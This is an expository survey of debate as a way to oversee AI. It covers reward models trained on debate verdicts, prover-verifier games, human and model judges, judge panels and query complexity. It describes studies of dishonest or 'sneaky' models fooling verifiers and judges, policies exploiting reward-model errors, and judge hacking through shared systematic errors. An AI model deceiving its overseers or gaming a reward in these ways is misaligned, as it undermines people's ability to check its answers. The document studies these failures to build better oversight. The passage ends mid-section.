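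Iterated amplification, which Christiano and others proposed in 2018, relies on compression at every step. A person splits a hard question into subquestions, a model answers those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, so it can help with harder questions in the next round. Each round compresses a larger tree of subquestions into the model. Irving and his co-authors, who found debate while trying to understand amplification, describe the two as nearly equivalent because debate's polynomial-length games and amplification's polynomial-depth recursion both give PSPACE.

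In their account, amplification trains three modules to save human time. The answerer goes straight from a question to an answer, like a policy after debate training. The questioner produces subquestions. The checker produces a combined answer from input that includes the question, the subquestions and their answers, so it resembles a judge who reads the transcript. None of the modules has to score a finished answer without access to what supports it. Each round also creates new training data by splitting up questions. A wrong answer to a subquestion can still spoil the combined answer, but in the basic version the answerer is trained to imitate, not to raise a score.

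Researchers have had some success with compressing the results of multi-agent debate, in which models discuss a question and no judge decides. In *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* (2025), several models debate until they reach a consensus answer, and a single model is then trained by reinforcement learning to match it. The trained model replaces its earlier version in the group, and the cycle repeats up to five times. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* describes a related method, MACA, which trains models to prefer the majority's reasoning to the minority's. It reports gains of 21.5% on the mathematics benchmark MathQA for models answering alone and 26.9% on the harder MATH benchmark for models debating in a group. Training on preferences between full chains of reasoning worked better than simply rewarding agreement with the majority.

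These results support the claim that a model can learn from debates to give better answers without debating. They provide little evidence about answer-only reward models, because the reward in *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* compares the answer with the group's consensus on the same question. If that consensus is wrong, the model learns one wrong answer. An answer-only reward model has to generalize from debate verdicts to answers that no one has debated, and an error in how it generalizes can affect every question where the policy can exploit it.

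### AlphaZero and the case for fresh labels

When an answer-only reward model predicts a verdict from a question and an answer, no debate follows to prove it wrong. AlphaZero became far stronger than any human Go player using the same kind of prediction, but further play tests its predictions. Its value network predicts who will win from a position, without seeing the rest of the game. AlphaZero uses these predictions to guide a search through possible continuations, and each training game continues until the rules of Go decide the winner. If the network overrates some kind of position, AlphaZero will head for such positions, lose from them, and learn from the losses.

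Debate training could use a value network in the same way. Reinforcement learning often subtracts a predicted reward from the actual one to reduce noise. A model that predicts the verdict from the question and the answer could provide this baseline for the arguments that follow. Its errors would matter little because the actual verdict would still determine the reward.

The AlphaZero comparison suggests holding new debates about the policy's latest outputs and retraining the reward model on the verdicts. In the invented example, only one in 200 randomly chosen fixes contains the trick on average. After best-of-100, about 39 in every 100 selected fixes contain it, and a critic who catches 90% would expose about 35 of those. Optimisation therefore makes the reward model's worst mistakes common enough to find with a small number of new debates.

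Gao and colleagues estimated how much this could help. If the policy travels the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, their formula for reinforcement learning predicts that the final gold reward rises by βd log k. Each doubling of the number of stages therefore adds the same amount. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage, that distances add up, and that k doesn't get too large. They hadn't tested it. Under the estimate, adding stages also doesn't reduce the loss from random noise. As the stages get shorter, the procedure approaches live debate, in which every output gets its own verdict. A developer can choose how many updates the policy makes between sets of debates.

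*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports the most instructive experiment on retraining. A small language model, the verifier, scored worked solutions to grade-school maths problems without a critic's help. A larger model, the prover, wrote the solutions and was rewarded for high-scoring ones that were correct when it played the "helpful" role, or wrong when it played the "sneaky" role. In every round, the researchers trained a new verifier from the same starting weights, on a mixture that included solutions by provers from earlier rounds.

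In the first few rounds, the sneaky prover learned to write wrong solutions that scored at least as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. It needed more training to do this in later rounds. The researchers also trained separate provers to attack the verifiers, including one whose only reward was the verifier's score. They counted this attack as a success once fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to it until round 4. After the initial round, none of the attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size.

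This is good evidence that an answer-only model can become much harder to fool if a developer keeps retraining it on attempts to fool it. However, Kirchner's group knew the correct answer to every problem, so all the labels were right. With debate verdicts, a critic would have to find the flaw in each sneaky solution, and these flaws became subtler from round to round. The verifier could also read the whole step-by-step solution, which gave it more information than a bare answer would. Larger verifiers weren't always better. Those as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because the prover could predict their mistakes. The team couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause, but the result is a warning for developers whose reward model and policy are the same size.

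The method also made the helpful prover less accurate than one trained only to get correct answers, though people found its solutions easier to check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes to avoid this loss of accuracy by training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution so that it is easy to check.

### When the answer is enough

The complexity argument applies to the hardest cases, and many tasks are easier. If an answer contains its own evidence, as a complete proof does, a reward model can check it without the debaters' arguments. If a flaw is easy to recognize from similar examples, a few thousand labels may be enough to train a reward model to detect it. How much a developer loses by dropping the debate depends on how much information the critic provided that the reward model can't get from the answer or learn from the labels.

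Elasky and colleagues found evidence for this in verdicts on code and logic problems. Debate gave better verdicts than consultancy in three of their five pairings of debater and judge. In those three, the critic was better at recognising wrong answers than a judge who saw only the problem and the answer. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage and including it didn't improve the verdicts. They present the rule as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. They also trained no model on the verdicts.

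Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained roughly this kind of reward model in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-role Debates as Feedback for Bias Mitigation in LLMs*. A language model played three people with different backgrounds, for example aged 20, 40 and 60, who discussed 2,000 topics per type of bias over five rounds. A model acting as referee rated the bias of each statement from 0 to 10. The researchers used these ratings to build at least 5,000 pairs of high-bias and low-bias statements, trained a reward model to prefer the less biased statement in each pair, and then optimised the policy against this model.

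Four models with about 7 billion parameters each were tested on BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal social bias. The columns give overall accuracy.

| Model | Untrained | Ordinary RLAIF | Supervised fine-tuning | Reward model from debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 44.2% | 60.1% | 62.9% | 63.4% |
| Llama2-7B | 40.6% | 59.5% | 60.7% | 62.8% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 37.7% | 55.6% | 57.6% | 59.3% |
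| Baichuan2-7B | 42.4% | 58.1% | 61.5% | 62.9% |

The reward model from debates beat ordinary RLAIF by three to five percentage points and supervised fine-tuning by half a point to two points, so a compressed reward can be useful. But bias usually shows in the wording of a statement, so a reward model can often detect it from the statement alone. The referee also rated individual statements instead of choosing a debate winner, and the debaters' roles served to elicit biased and unbiased statements. Since there was little to lose through compression on this task, the result is compatible with the argument against compression.

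In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong model trains on labels from a weaker model, in the hope that the student will surpass its teacher. Two studies used debates to make those labels. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), two helper models argue for and against a proposed answer to a science question, and the weak model reads their final explanations before labelling the answer. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) trained weak models with strong debaters' arguments as context and combined several of them to make the labels more reliable. It reports better results on OpenAI's weak-to-strong language benchmarks. In both studies, debate improves the labels and the student learns to imitate them. Compression should do the most harm when the student generates thousands of new answers in search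 of one that the labeller would overrate, and neither experiment includes that step.

Sukovic and Radanovic (2024), in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, came closest to comparing a live debate with a judge that sees no debate. They trained a policy to choose treatments for patients with sepsis. For each decision, one debater argued for the policy's choice and another for a baseline policy's choice. Each debater revealed three of the 44 facts recorded about the patient. A small network saw only these six facts and decided which treatment they justified better. The policy's reward combined this verdict with the ordinary reward for treating patients well. The researchers also trained a policy with a judge that saw all 44 facts and no debate. The two policies were about equally good at choosing treatments, and their choices could be justified about equally well.

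So a model that sees the whole case can match a live debate when the case is small enough for it to read. In this experiment, debate found the few facts that mattered, which would save a doctor time. The setting was also mild because the judge without a debate learned from preferences about patients and treatments rather than from debate verdicts, and because both policies learned from stored patient records, which gave them little chance to find odd outputs that a judge might overrate.

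No published experiment appears to have directly compared the two uses of debate verdicts. Such an experiment would train two copies of one policy on the same task, one against live debates and the other against an answer-only reward model fitted to verdicts from the same judge, and measure how often each gives correct answers. If the argument against compression is right, both policies should improve at first, but the one trained on stored verdicts should then continue to gain reward while its accuracy levels off or falls. Refreshing the labels more often should delay this. On tasks where the critic has no information that the reward model can't learn, the two policies should be equally accurate.

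## Can a model stand in for the human judge?

A developer who holds a live debate about every output needs a verdict on each one. If a training run has 100,000 debates and a person takes 20 minutes to judge each, the judging takes more than 33,000 hours, about a year's work for 17 people. Nearly all the debates therefore have to go to a transcript judge, a model that predicts the person's verdict from the whole debate.

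In 2018, Irving and colleagues hoped that a less capable model could do most of the judging. They noted that a simulated environment can produce training samples much faster than a developer can question people, so debate would struggle to compete if people had to judge all of it. Their hope depends on judging being easier than debating, as it is in Go, where an amateur can't find the moves a professional would play but can count the score at the end of the professional's game.

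People can misjudge a debate, whereas the rules of Go always determine the winner correctly. A model that judges transcripts may predict the human verdict perfectly even when that verdict is wrong, and comparing the two verdicts won't reveal the mistake.

### Freezing the judge or retraining it

In their experiment with handwritten digits, Irving and colleagues trained the judge first and kept it fixed while the debaters played. They thought training the judge and the debaters together would be a particularly bad test of debate, because it "assumes knowledge of the truth at game time". To correct the judge after a game, somebody has to know which digit the image shows. A developer who knows that can reward the debater for naming the right digit without a debate.

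A developer can update a model judge without knowing the correct answers by training it to agree with people who read the debates and decide. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* proposes a plan of this kind. Skilled judges who aren't experts in the subject first get calibration training so that, for example, they are right about 80% of the time when they say they are 80% sure. They then judge debates on many kinds of question, a model learns from their verdicts, and debaters train by self-play against that model. As the debaters improve, people keep judging new debates and the developer keeps correcting the model.

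A frozen judge keeps its weaknesses throughout training, so the debaters have the whole run to find them. Suppose they learn that the judge accepts any argument that ends with a confident summary. Retraining the judge on people's verdicts on a sample of the latest debates can teach it to ignore the summary, but only if the summary doesn't sway people too. Retraining also changes the reward mid-run, so a debater that starts to win more may have improved or may just be facing a more lenient judge.

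The researchers behind the plan also worried that a judge about as capable as the debaters might ignore the debate and learn to predict verdicts from its own knowledge. Its verdicts could then teach the debaters only what the judge already knew. Training the judge on human verdicts instead of correct answers might help, but they weren't sure this would be enough. The fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo judge in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* was an early attempt at a stand-in for the human judge.

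### How well people judge debates

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, researchers at New York University recruited 19 people, most of them from the university's debate team, to argue about and judge hard questions on science-fiction stories. As in the later experiment by Khan's group, only the debaters could read the story, and one of them had to defend a wrong answer. The stories averaged about 28,000 characters. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be verified quotes. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue.

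The researchers scored each judge with the formula

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability she finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times she chose to continue. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. If she says 90%, she scores about −0.15 when she is right and −3.3 when she is wrong, before the deduction for length. Her expected score is highest when she reports what she really believes.

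People judged all the sessions, but GPT-4 argued in some of them. The table gives judge accuracy, with the number of sessions in brackets.

| Who argued | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% (154) | 74% (96) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87) | 80% (76) |

The ten-point advantage of human debate over consultancy is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the comparison wasn't fully controlled because the researchers introduced consultancy only partway through the project. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 debated poorly, often repeating quotes and rarely engaging with its opponent's points. In the human debates, judges decided after 2.7 rounds on average and had seen only 3.5% of the story. The researchers estimated that ambiguous or faulty questions limited achievable accuracy to about 92.5%.

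Developers who want to train a model on such verdicts should also look at the judges' mistakes. Even when judges were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time. In a quarter of the wrong verdicts on human debates, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. A minimum debate length would prevent that. In 29% of these wrong verdicts, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition the judge held, and a transcript judge trained on the verdicts could learn the same intuition.

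The researchers took about six months to collect these 413 sessions. The reward models trained by Gao's group needed about five times as many labels before they did much better than chance. A transcript judge should need fewer labels because its input includes the arguments. Models can now write those arguments quickly, but a person who doesn't already know the answer still has to read each debate.

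### People and models as judges of the same questions

Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that people judged more accurately than language models in every protocol they tried. Carro and colleagues made a more detailed comparison in October 2026. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most people, such as quantum computers and mirror-image molecules. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it funded exploratory research and then gave up. Someone who thinks nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will find the false statement more plausible.

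Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements over three rounds, in turns of at most 100 words. Before the debate, each judge stated a belief about the general topic and chose one of the two statements. About half of the judges held the correct general belief. After the debate, all the judges chose again.

Ninety-two people judged a pair of statements, read a debate, and then judged the same pair again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. About 21% switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and 4% switched the other way. Another 80 people questioned a single consultant. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

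Debate improved people's accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but only from below chance to slightly above it, and with only 92 judges the final figure is consistent with guessing. When Carro and colleagues changed the final question to a different pair of statements on the same general topic, accuracy was 58.4%, also not significantly better than chance. No domain expert had checked the statements.

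The researchers also tested eight language models as judges. The table compares the human judges with the five commercial models and one small open model, each run without instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
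| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. The study's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, refers to the change in accuracy. All five commercial models were more accurate than people both before and after the debate. Many of the facts were probably in their training data, so they had less to learn from the debaters.

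To imitate judges who start out mistaken, the researchers used a system prompt to tell the models to hold either the true or the false general belief. Accuracy before the debate was then close to 50%. Debate raised it significantly for Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 50.3% to 60.1%) and GPT-4o (from 53.8% to 60.9%), but hardly changed it for the other three commercial models. So some models corrected their judgements, though less than people did.

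The difference is clearest among judges with a false general belief. Debate raised accuracy from 20% to 44% for people and from 4% to 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but lowered it from 13% to 8% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 17% to 6% for GPT-5.2. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been following instructions, because the prompt asked them both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how a model would respond if it had learned a false belief in training.

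### What these verdicts would reward

Suppose a developer had used these verdicts as rewards, with 1 for the winner of each debate and 0 for the loser. With people as judges, the true statement would have earned 0.58 on average and the false one 0.42. This reward is noisy, but over many debates it can still push a model towards true answers. With Claude Sonnet 4 judging from its assigned beliefs, the averages would have been 0.51 and 0.49, so the reward would barely have favoured true answers.

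With GPT-5.2 and no assigned beliefs, they would have been 0.90 and 0.10. On these questions, a developer should prefer GPT-5.2's verdicts to people's. But GPT-5.2 was already right 85% of the time without a debate, so the result gives her little reason to trust it on questions it can't answer, which are the ones debate is meant for. She can check how much the debate contributes by asking the judge each question with and without the transcript.

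The reward also depends on who the judges are. Judges with a false general belief were still right only 44% of the time after the debate, so if every judge shared that belief, the false statement would earn more than the true one. The average reward favoured the truth only because other judges had started with the correct belief.

### Errors that more votes do not remove

An error is systematic if it recurs in the same direction whenever the same kind of case comes up. One can write judge j's score for a transcript x as

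rⱼ(x) = q(x) + b(x) + cⱼ(x) + ε

where q is the score the transcript deserves, b is an error that all the judges share, cⱼ is an error particular to judge j, and ε is random variation each time she judges. Asking one model eight times and averaging its votes, as Kenton's group did, reduces only ε. Averaging over different judges also reduces cⱼ. The shared error b stays, however many judges there are.

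Suppose each judge gets 30% of debates wrong. If their errors are independent, a majority vote of three judges is wrong about 22% of the time, and a vote of seven about 13%. If they all get the same 30% of debates wrong, a panel of any size is wrong 30% of the time. Collecting more verdicts to train a transcript judge doesn't remove these shared errors either. Irving and colleagues pointed out that a model trained on human labels can improve on them only by removing unsystematic errors.

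Debaters can make a judge's rare systematic error decide the outcome. Suppose the judge in the debate about primes below 64 is right about every number except 51, which she wrongly thinks is prime. Alice can say there are 19 primes, count 51 among them and give true counts everywhere else. Bob has to steer the debate to 51, since that is her only false claim, and there the judge sides with Alice. If Alice instead gives the correct total of 18, Bob can steer to 51 and win, so the judge is wrong in both cases. An extra turn would solve this problem, because the honest debater could point out that 51 is 3 times 17, but some human errors may persist whatever the debaters argue.

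*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) studies this danger. According to Carro and colleagues, it shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and it argues that a judge has to be reliable on the worst claims the debaters can reach. The experiment with Claude Opus 4.5 was an easier test because its debaters argued for assigned statements and could not search for a claim that would mislead the judge.

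### Do panels of judges help?

In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether you already believe its conclusion. They suggested taking a majority vote, giving more weight to better judges, training judges, or identifying the questions that people can't judge with confidence. Irving returned to the limits of human judgement in *Research Areas in Cognitive Science*, a 2025 research agenda for the UK AI Security Institute. Carro and colleagues cite the agenda among the proposals for using several judges, an idea they then tested.

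When people who had read the same debate were grouped into threes, the majority vote was right in 43.1% of the 72 groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by the judges' stated confidence raised the latter figure to 65.3%. Across all the verdicts people gave after a debate, 61% were right, compared with 74% of those with a confidence of at least 75. In a separate condition, people discussed the debate in a chat room for three to ten minutes after reading it. This didn't improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Adding two language models to a chat with one person gave a small gain that wasn't significant.

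For panels of models, the researchers assigned true and false general beliefs as before. The table shows final accuracy after debate and any discussion.

| Type of panel | Three judges | Seven judges |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model, majority vote | 53.8% | 56.3% |
| Copies of one model, vote weighted by confidence | 55.3% | 62.1% |
| Copies of one model, discussion | 50.0% | 48.1% |
| Copies of one model, discussion with forced consensus | 44.0% | Not tested |
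| Different models, discussion | 63.1% | 64.3% |

None of the differences between three and seven judges is statistically significant. The weighted vote of seven did well, but it was already 63.1% accurate before the debate. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, a statistically significant gain. Among seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges with a true general belief gave up the right answer in 16.5% of cases, and those with a false belief adopted it in 8.6%. With different models, judges with a true belief gave up the right answer in 11.1% of cases, and those with a false belief adopted it in 27.8%.

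The test of panel size was hard because majorities were always two to one or four to three, and half of the panels started with a majority that held the false belief. If no judge had changed its mind, voting would have been right about half the time at either size. The experiment shows that copies of a misled model don't correct one another's mistakes, but it is weaker evidence about large panels whose members make different mistakes. The researchers also gave the different models different personas, so the benefit of diversity could come from the models or the personas. They didn't test a simple vote among different models, which would be the way to use a diverse panel in training that takes the least computation.

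### How little of a debate a judge has to read

A developer could collect more human verdicts if people had to read only a small part of each debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses how small that part can be. It defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (0s and 1s) a judge must inspect, across the question and the transcript, to decide a debate correctly. It proves that the problems debate can decide efficiently are exactly those for which this number grows no faster than a multiple of log n, where n is the length of the question in bits.

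The main technique is cross-examination. Alice writes out all s steps of a computation, each of which combines two bits into one. Bob points to a step he says is wrong. The judge reads the step's number, which takes log₂ s bits, then its two inputs and Alice's result, for a total of log₂ s + 3 bits. To apply this to any debate, Alice writes out the computation the judge would have used to reach a verdict from the whole transcript, and Bob disputes one step.

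The judge can't do much better than this. Each bit she inspects can determine where she looks next, so if she inspects ℓ bits, there are fewer than 2ˡ places she might look. If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit question, ℓ must be at least log₂ n. For a million-bit question, this is about 20, the figure Brown-Cohen and colleagues give for the judge's work. Harder problems may need more, but if the judge's computation has n³ steps, the upper bound is still only 63 bits.

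The theorem assumes that the judge is a known program that makes no mistakes and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Nobody can write out how a person or a large language model reaches a verdict as a list of simple operations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the debaters can't see how the judge works or have limited abilities. Their measure also counts bits, but a person may need a long time to understand the one claim in dispute. Irving and colleagues suspected that people would judge less well if they could see only a few statements of a long debate at a time, even though the theory allows this restriction.

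Suppose debaters could narrow each dispute to a claim that a person can check in two minutes instead of 20. Judging 100,000 debates would still take more than 3,300 hours, so the developer would need a transcript judge. But for the same money, she could collect ten times as many human verdicts to train and check that judge. The risk is that when the verdict depends on a single claim, an error about that claim decides the debate, as with the judge who is wrong about 51.

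### A frontier judge or a weaker, trusted one

A developer can use the most capable model available as the judge. It can follow more complicated arguments than an older model and should make fewer mistakes. If she believes her newest model is at least as well aligned as its predecessors, she has little reason to choose a less capable one. She can also fine-tune it on human verdicts about the small claims that decide debates.

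But a judge built from the same model as the debaters probably shares their blind spots, and the debaters may be able to predict its mistakes, as the prover perhaps did with the largest verifiers in the experiment by Kirchner's group. People also can't directly check a frontier judge on arguments that only it can follow. If the newest model is misaligned, using it as the judge also gives it control of the reward.

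A weaker model that the developer has used and tested for years is less likely to deceive her. It also better matches the situation debate is meant for, in which the judge is weaker than the debaters. But it has to be good enough to follow the debate. Gemma-3-4B would have been more accurate without reading the arguments, and a weak judge may summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the gap between judge and debaters is neither very small nor very large. They call this tentative because they didn't vary the gap directly, and people, who were presumably furthest behind the debaters, benefited most. None of their judges was a frontier model by October 2026, so the study can't show how well one would do.

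A developer can also have a frontier model judge every debate and a weaker model from another family judge a sample. People then read the debates where the models disagree, along with some chosen at random, since both models may have made the same mistake.

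## How much does debate help when nothing is trained on the verdicts?

Debate used only to check answers has raised judge accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points, but it has sometimes lowered it. The largest gains come from experiments in which the debaters had read a text that the judge could not see. When the judge can see everything the debaters see, a critic helps only some judges, and a single critique helps about as much as a longer exchange.

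### What it costs to check one answer

The simplest version takes three model calls, one each for a proposer to answer, a critic to examine the answer, and a judge to decide. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, two debaters argued for three rounds, making six arguments in total. The researchers sampled 16 candidates for each argument and had a model rate them all, so one debate took 96 candidates and 96 ratings. A model judge then read the transcript twice, with the debaters' order swapped the second time, because model judges tend to favour an answer for its position. Human judges take longer. Across the whole study, they gave 6,476 verdicts in over a thousand hours, or at least nine minutes each.

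Using debate only as a check requires a new debate for every question, while a proposer trained on debates can answer in one call. If a training run needs 100,000 debates, checking uses more compute than training after about 100,000 questions, leaving aside the compute needed to update the weights. But checking doesn't train any model to repeat an argument that fooled the judge.

Even without training, a developer can exploit a judge's errors through best-of-N. Khan and colleagues used best-of-N to select arguments for answers they had assigned, so the selection could change the judge's accuracy but not the answers. Arcadia Alignment used it to select the answers themselves, which let them measure the proposer's accuracy.

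*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in consultancy. Comparing debate with consultancy therefore gives some idea of what an opponent would add to the way people already use models.

### When only the debaters have read the text

The table shows judge accuracy in the reading experiments by Khan and colleagues, with best-of-16 debaters and consultants. Unaided judges saw only the question and two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

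| Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The model judge, GPT-4-Turbo, scored 92.5% when it could read the story. Debate closed about 60% of the gap between judging unaided and reading the text.

The researchers used best-of-N selection to choose the most persuasive of 16 arguments. They placed each argument beside a stock reply that only asserted the other answer, and a copy of GPT-4-Turbo that hadn't read the story gave its probability of siding with the debater. The argument with the highest probability went into the debate. They also tried critique-and-refinement, in which another model writes several critiques of a draft and the debater rewrites the draft using the most helpful one. This made debaters more persuasive than no optimisation did, but best-of-N worked better for the same number of model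 calls.

Since the rater and the judge were the same model, this procedure optimised the debaters against their judge. The judge nevertheless became more accurate. Across 20 versions of the debaters, greater persuasiveness helped them more when they argued for the correct answer than for the wrong one. But in consultancy, best-of-N helped consultants most when they argued for wrong answers, and judge accuracy fell. The researchers suggest that models trained to be honest already argue well for correct answers, so they have more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

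This result gives some reason to hope that rewarding persuasion in a debate would reward truth, but it depends heavily on a tool that checked every quotation against the story and marked it as verified or unverified. The judge was more accurate when it saw only the quotes than when it saw quotes and arguments together. It did worst with arguments alone, because a debater with the wrong answer could invent a plot to support it. Much of the gain therefore came from reliable evidence, and the arguments around it helped the wrong side.

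Longer debates didn't help either. Model judges did best after one or two rounds, and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo became less accurate after that. Human judges did equally well whether or not they could question the debaters. When they reached a wrong verdict, the most common cause, found in 67% of cases, was that the honest debater had chosen poor quotes.

People's confidence also helped predict whether their verdicts were correct. Those who read a finished debate were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of these were correct. A developer could accept those verdicts and send the remaining questions to an expert. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Model judges' confidence was less useful because they were overconfident. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when the two answers swapped places,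 yet was more than 98% confident both times.

### When the judge can see everything

The same researchers found no such benefit when judge and debaters had the same information. With GPT-4 as both judge and debaters, debate did worse on nine of ten benchmarks than the best way of prompting a single model. Claude 2, a weaker model, didn't answer any better when it was given arguments written by GPT-4.

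In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested this more widely, with nine tasks, 128 questions per task and about five million model calls. Three tasks hid a text from the judge, and there debate again beat both consultancy and unaided judging for all but the weakest judge. But every judge did better still when it simply read the text. Five tasks hid nothing and tested mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. On these, debate still beat consultancy, but its advantage over letting the judge answer alone depended on the judge:

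| Judge of debates between copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro | Effect of debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Less accurate |

The researchers think Gemma was too weak to learn much from the debates, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro had nothing to learn from copies of itself. They regard the middle two rows as the best test of scalable oversight, and conclude that debate gave a small benefit or none. They suspect judges would improve with some training in judging debates, since developers usually train models to answer questions directly.

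The researchers also read 12 debates about logic puzzles that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, even though the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's case. Pointing out a flaw is therefore not enough if the judge can't follow the objection.

Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference. Neither did replacing best-of-4, in which the debater's own model picked the most persuasive of four arguments without input from the judge, with a single sample. Kenton and colleagues call both results mildly negative signs for debate as a training method, though best-of-4 is a weaker test than best-of-16.

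Debate looked better when the model could choose which answer to defend. On tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, the model chose correctly 84% of the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would be 84% accurate without detecting any mistakes. Judges in open consultancy came close to always agreeing with it. Compared with them, judges in open debate were slightly worse at recognising correct answers but much better at recognising wrong ones.

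An invented example shows how accuracy can hide this difference. A proposer gives 84 correct answers and 16 wrong ones, and two judges assess them:

| | With a consultant | With a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted, of 84 | 80 | 72 |
| Wrong answers rejected, of 16 | 3 | 10 |
| Judge accuracy | 83% | 82% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

The last row uses a measure that gives the two kinds of answer equal weight. For each kind, one first calculates

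F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

With the critic, the judge catches 10 wrong answers, misses 6 and rejects 12 correct ones. Her F1 is 20/38, or 0.53, for wrong answers and 0.89 for correct answers. Macro-F1 is the average of the two. A judge who accepted every answer would have 84% accuracy but a macro-F1 of 0.46.

### Borrowing a stronger model's judgement

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested when a critic helps a weaker judge label answers, measuring performance by macro-F1. They used 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. In each pairing of judge and stronger model, the stronger model played both proposer and critic. Neither the critic nor the consultant had to argue for a position it thought false.

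| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Macro-F1, debate minus consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
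| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

The first three gains are statistically significant. With a simpler judge prompt, the first gain shrank to 7.3 points. The researchers consider this estimate more reliable, so they put the range at 7 to 16 points. The last two differences are not significant, though the experiment could have missed gains of up to about three to five points.

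In the three pairs that gained, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while the share of correct answers it rejected stayed about the same. The critic often gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which the program would fail. Replacing the critic with a second consultant, which independently wrote and defended its own answer, didn't help in the two code pairs where the researchers tried it. Macro-F1 didn't change significantly for one pair and fell by 5.6 points for the other.

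Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help, one of which is that the critic must classify answers better than a judge who sees no critique. In one of the two pairs that didn't gain from debate, the critic was slightly worse, and in the other it was only 0.7 points better. Models in all five pairs were better at checking answers than at producing them, so this advantage doesn't predict which judges will benefit.

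The judge must also check the critic's claims. The researchers reviewed a sample of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. Judges in the three successful pairs did so in at least 78% of cases. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67–82% of cases without a critic but in only 16–31% with one, and Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. When a critic was added, these two judges summarised its objection as if it were testimony instead of checking it.

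Both conditions held in the same three pairs and failed in the same two, so nobody can tell from these results whether one matters more. The successful pairs also included the most capable models and both puzzle pairs. The rule is therefore still a hypothesis, and the researchers recommend that developers measure both conditions on their own tasks before relying on debate.

Another experiment shows more clearly what the critic contributes. The researchers reused the code debates by Qwen3.5-122B and changed only the judge's size and prompt. The table shows macro-F1 for four amounts of information.

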